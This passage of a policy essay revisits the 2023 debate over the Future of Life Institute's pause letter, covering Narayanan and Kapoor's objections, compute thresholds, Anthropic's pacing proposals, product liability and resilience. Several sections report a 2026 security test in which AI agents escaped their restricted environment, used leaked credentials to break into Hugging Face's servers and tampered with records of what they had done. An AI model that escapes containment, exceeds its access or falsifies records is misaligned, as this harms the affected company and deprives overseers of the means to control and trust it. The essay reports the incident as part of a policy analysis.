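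Narayanan nonetheless gave up the claim. After Hoes and Gilardi published their results, he wrote on social media that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He thought distraction had shown up neither in individual opinions, which they had studied, nor in the coalitions of advocates who influence policy. He cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI as one of many cases in which people concerned with safety and people concerned with ethics had benefited from each other, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

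### Policy and money after the letter

The executive order supports Narayanan's change of mind. It dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs at a time when extinction was getting more attention than ever. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, called the order "quite comprehensive", though she had warned that same month that putting hypothetical harms first shifts resources and legislative attention. According to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, both camps supported the order and the EU's AI Act. Members of Congress also introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights.

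Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of current harms in a speech two days after the order, but *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) objected that she still based policy on the idea of "safe AI". The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence that existential risk crowded out other concerns. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organizers said that existing national and international bodies were the best place to deal with other harms.

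Groups that work on present harms do not seem to have lost funding. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021. That month it also gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, the institute that published the "Stochastic Parrots" authors' reply to FLI. In November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

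Public interest did not fall either. Google searches for most of the best-known AI ethics researchers and organizations were at least as frequent after the spring of 2023 as before. After adjusting for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk were associated with somewhat fewer searches for copyright and somewhat more for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other topics showed no clear relationship. Critics of the extinction debate, including Narayanan, also gained Twitter followers faster during it.

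This evidence is weak. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so ethics groups might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Grants to two organizations are a tiny part of research funding and don't show which problems scientists chose to study. A list of bills doesn't show how much time legislators and their staff spent on each danger, or how they would have spent it otherwise.

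Climate change is an older case of the same problem. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet campaigners talk far more about the climate. Over the past decade, exposure to outdoor pollution has fallen in richer countries and stayed flat, at very high levels, in poorer ones. This case is no easier to interpret, because nobody can say what would have happened without the climate campaign.

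### Did fear help the companies?

Narayanan changed his mind about distraction but did not withdraw the charge of hype. The Future of Life Institute had answered that charge too, writing that AI was already competitive with people at a wide variety of tasks and that the institute knew of no natural barrier to AGI. It conceded that it might be wrong, but argued that the implications would be profound if it was right.

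Narayanan and Kapoor had a point about FLI's evidence. When FLI answered the charge of hype, it still relied on statements by the heads of AI labs and on OpenAI's account of how GPT-4 could trick a worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. But a warning about where AI is heading is not hype if it proves correct, and AI's progress since March 2023 has made FLI's letter look less exaggerated than it did then.

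Lazar and colleagues argued in their 2023 essay that fear leads to rules that favour AI companies. They wrote that industry leaders who signed the extinction statement had proposed regulations that would "further cement their power", such as OpenAI's Sam Altman's proposal for a government agency to license AI companies. Licensing can protect established firms, which can more easily afford lawyers and audits, or it can put those firms under public control, depending on how legislators write the law.

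Transformer reported that tech companies were alone in opposing mandatory rules, and that their lobbyists were making progress in Congress. If fear reliably produced rules that the companies liked, we would expect them to welcome regulation. A company can still profit from a reputation for building something very powerful while it fights the rules that such power might call for. That part of the charge is plausible but hard to measure, because investors had plenty of other reasons to be excited about AI in 2023.

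Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that hype about capabilities and existential risk would probably lead companies to lock down their models even more. This matters for safety because outside researchers have trouble finding flaws in a system they cannot examine. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that OpenAI had already cited the danger of propaganda as one reason for revealing so little about GPT-4.

That example shows that companies use safety to justify secrecy, but not that the letter or the fear of extinction was responsible. OpenAI made that decision before the letter appeared, and propaganda is not an existential risk. In its report on the model, OpenAI also gave competition as a reason for withholding details, and a company with rivals has that reason whether or not anyone is afraid of AI.

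Fear of AI made some people favour closed models. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that very large models should have oversight but did not all need to be publicly accessible. But policy did not immediately favour closed models. Narayanan and Kapoor judged that Biden's executive order was, on balance, good news for people who favour openness in AI. In July 2023, four months after the letter, Meta let anyone download its new Llama 2 models.

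Critics still make the complaint about distraction and hype, although Narayanan no longer supports half of it. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" discussion of AI in September 2026, as they had at least once a year since FLI's letter. There were two triggers. An Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. And in a security test, AI agents escaped their restricted environment, used leaked passwords and keys to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tampered with records of what they had done.

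A break-in at a real company is a present harm, so attention to it is hardly a distraction. Sinha's argument about language is stronger. Terms such as "rogue agency" encourage people to imagine a mind where there is software, and Sinha argues that panic about such minds and utopian hype about AI both rest on misleading metaphors. That same month, President Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. He accepted the idea of enormously powerful AI and treated it as a reason to race, the opposite of what FLI had asked for.

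## Could a pause have worked, and what did they propose instead?

Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection was to the pause itself, and it would hold even if FLI's fears were justified. They thought FLI had a "containment mindset", meaning that it hoped to make AI safe by restricting who could build or hold it, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. They argued in their AI Snake Oil post that this would not work for LLMs, which cost orders of magnitude less to build than nuclear weapons. That cost was falling rapidly, and the know-how was already widespread. Over the previous six months, they wrote, increases in size had stopped being the main source of new capabilities, and developers were getting more out of LLMs by connecting them to each other and to other software. Developers were also shrinking LLMs. A 4 GB model based on Meta's LLaMA could already run on a 2020 MacBook Air, and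 Narayanan and Kapoor put its capabilities in the same class as those of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020.

In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) argued that the pause would bind only the few developers able to train anything larger than GPT-4, and that six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. FLI based the threshold on training compute because most researchers considered it a good proxy for a model's power. It also cited as a precedent the halt to research that biologists had agreed to before the Asilomar conference.

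### Recalling old models or not training new ones

The two sides were partly talking about different things. The MacBook example is a good argument against recalling a released model, since finding and deleting every downloaded copy is practically impossible. But FLI had asked for a pause on training larger models, which only requires the few organizations with enough chips to refrain. The laptop also could only run the model, which Meta had trained on a large cluster of specialized chips.

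Cost and know-how do matter for training, but the comparison with nuclear weapons is little help in judging whether a pause could have worked. That depends on how many organizations could afford a training run bigger than GPT-4's, and in March 2023 very few could. The argument about size is a stronger objection to the pause. If size no longer mattered much, a pause on larger models would achieve little even if every lab complied, because companies would go on connecting existing models to email, files and the web.

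FLI's precedent from biology partly supports its case. Experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, were cheap compared with nuclear weapons and the know-how was spreading, yet the halt held until the Asilomar conference drew up rules for doing the research safely. So cheap technology and widespread know-how don't by themselves make restraint impossible. But most of the biologists were academics who depended on public funding, and their funders could enforce the rules, whereas AI companies compete for customers and investors. FLI recognized this pressure and thought the labs might welcome a commitment that eased it for all of them at once.

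### How far behind is everyone else?

FLI was probably right in 2023 that nobody would catch up in six months. Meta's Llama 2 was still well short of GPT-4 that July.

The gap is now smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured it for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka took each model's score on an index that puts models from different years on a common scale, then found when a publicly available proprietary model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

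Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months on an index from the research group Epoch AI. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in cybersecurity. Raschka also notes that the labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make their real lead longer.

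If the leading American labs alone had stopped training for six months in 2026, Moonshot might well have caught up before they resumed. FLI had asked for a pause that included all the key actors, but that now means Chinese as well as American companies, and an agreement between rival governments is much harder to reach than one between a few firms in California and London.

But these figures do not show that anyone can build a leading model. The companies behind the best open-weight models have their own large computing clusters. Finished models did spread, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but FLI was right that few organizations could make them.

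### What efficiency does to a compute limit

Legislators have since adopted compute thresholds, though not to pause training. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Any fixed threshold is a problem because developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single measure of capability, C, and assumed that it depends on training compute, F, like this:

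C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Llama models, because models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

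A capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ after t years. The table also gives the results for both ends of the very wide range that Ho and colleagues found.

| Time from now | No improvement | Sixfold a year | Fiftyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Six months | 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁵ |
| One year | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁴ |

On the central estimate, a ban on training runs of 10²⁶ operations or more would keep this capability out of reach today. Six months later, a developer could reach it with less than half the permitted compute. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and even a tenfold cut, to 10²⁵, would delay developers by only about 15 months.

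A fixed limit on compute would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms would add about 0.3 units of capability a year if compute stayed the same, while the leading models have been gaining 0.55 a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The limit would therefore have removed a little under half of the yearly gain.

It might remove more than that, because some algorithms only help much at large scale. Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique saves 10% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer legally limited to small training runs would miss most of that benefit.

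#### Limits that don't rely on compute

Anthropic's figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about size. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers refine it. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can produce such gains.

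Narayanan and Kapoor had expected the gains to come from thousands of apps and plugins, but many came from better training inside a handful of companies. A government can still supervise those companies if it finds something better to measure than model size.

In 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations misses some strong models, and says the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user concludes that treaties based on monitoring large computing clusters may fail because smaller, unmonitored ones could soon be enough. Another user replies that Anthropic had said "most" of its models fell below 10²⁶, so the strongest may have needed more.

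Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would at least account for better pretraining methods, which a compute limit does not. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab could make its models much more capable without changing their loss.

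### What became of the pause

No general pause followed in 2023. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, so studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a pause for technical research, but it is weaker against FLI's other purpose of setting up regulators and auditors, which governments could have begun without waiting for better models.

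By September 2026, though, Amodei wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement), and AI agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers during a test. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, that democratic governments and the industry jointly govern the pace of progress, and that the United States seek an agreement with China.

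Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but asked whether the industry should police itself at all, given that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. According to Scientific American, Anthropic has also suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected this kind of comparison in 2023.

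In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great and companies can build it safely. Anthropic did delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, and moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and similar work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

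The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks this is far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

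Lifland's group also modelled how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because the company's research would continue. A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build later ones, would gain more time. Amodei suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic is trying 14 days, which would gain about two weeks if it always followed the rule.

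These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, but they suggest a weakness in FLI's original request. FLI wanted to pause training runs above a certain size, and the labs could have spent the six months improving their algorithms.

Others want to go further than Lifland. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 85 km/h.

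### Regulating products instead

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed regulating the applications of LLMs through product safety and consumer protection. They thought the rules should differ between uses such as search, personal assistants and medicine, because the harms differ. For example, a regulator could require the maker of an app that uses an LLM to advise people about their symptoms to test it on realistic cases, warn users about its limits and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The regulator could do this without controlling who can train or download the LLM.

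European law now does some of this. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. If the app told someone with a heart attack to lie down and rest, the patient could claim compensation without proving that the maker had been careless. The patient would still have to show that the app was defective and caused the injury, but a court can presume this where the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company that supplied the LLM may be liable too. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability that FLI had supported.

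The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company that builds such software into a product is liable for that product, so the law can protect the product's users even when the underlying model is on thousands of laptops. It offers much less protection against a criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home.

Product law also does little about harm that occurs before a product exists. The agents that entered Hugging Face's servers were in a test, and no customer had bought anything. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued for negligence, but compensation comes after the damage and is useless if the damage is irreparable. Amodei therefore wants companies to assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and wants governments to be able to block either step. He argues for regulation in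 addition to product liability in a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough by itself.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) offers a partial answer. It argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a test with a live internet connection as deployment, which would make the Hugging Face break-in fit their theory. But deployment would then begin well before a product goes on sale, and the rules would have to begin that early too.

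### From product safety to resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor set out a broader position in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they meant that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will transform the economy over decades because organizations take a long time to change. They put electricity and the internet in the same category, so "normal" did not mean minor. They also warned that drastic measures to control superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, for example by increasing inequality.

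For catastrophic risks, they recommended resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, this could mean keeping backups, repairing flaws faster and designing networks so that one break-in does not shut down a hospital. These defences work equally well whether an attacker uses a company's model or a downloaded one.

The essay was so influential that Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter after it in September 2025. They wrote that they were shifting their focus from AI's present and near-term effects to its medium-term future, a notable change given that they had accused FLI of neglecting the present. They also wrote that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. Laws, customers and physical experiments would still constrain a better-designed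 system.

In the July 2026 keynote, Narayanan was more guarded. He said the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, such as recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously without "losing sleep over it", and did not think any lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

In November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research group called STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they describe advanced AI as transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and make measuring AI self-improvement one of their main research topics. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results are consistent with Amodei's claim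 that AI is already speeding up AI development, because much of that development is coding and other work that a computer can check.

This is far from "fever dreams about AGI", but their view of containment has hardly changed. Kapoor and colleagues still expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on restricting access to AI. They criticize some of the industry's strongest opponents for treating slower progress as the main way to keep society safe.

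Narayanan and Kapoor now accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. Building resilience takes time because hospitals and governments replace their software slowly. If open-weight models trail the best closed models by six or seven months in hacking, defenders have about that long to use the closed models to find and repair flaws before attackers can download something similar.
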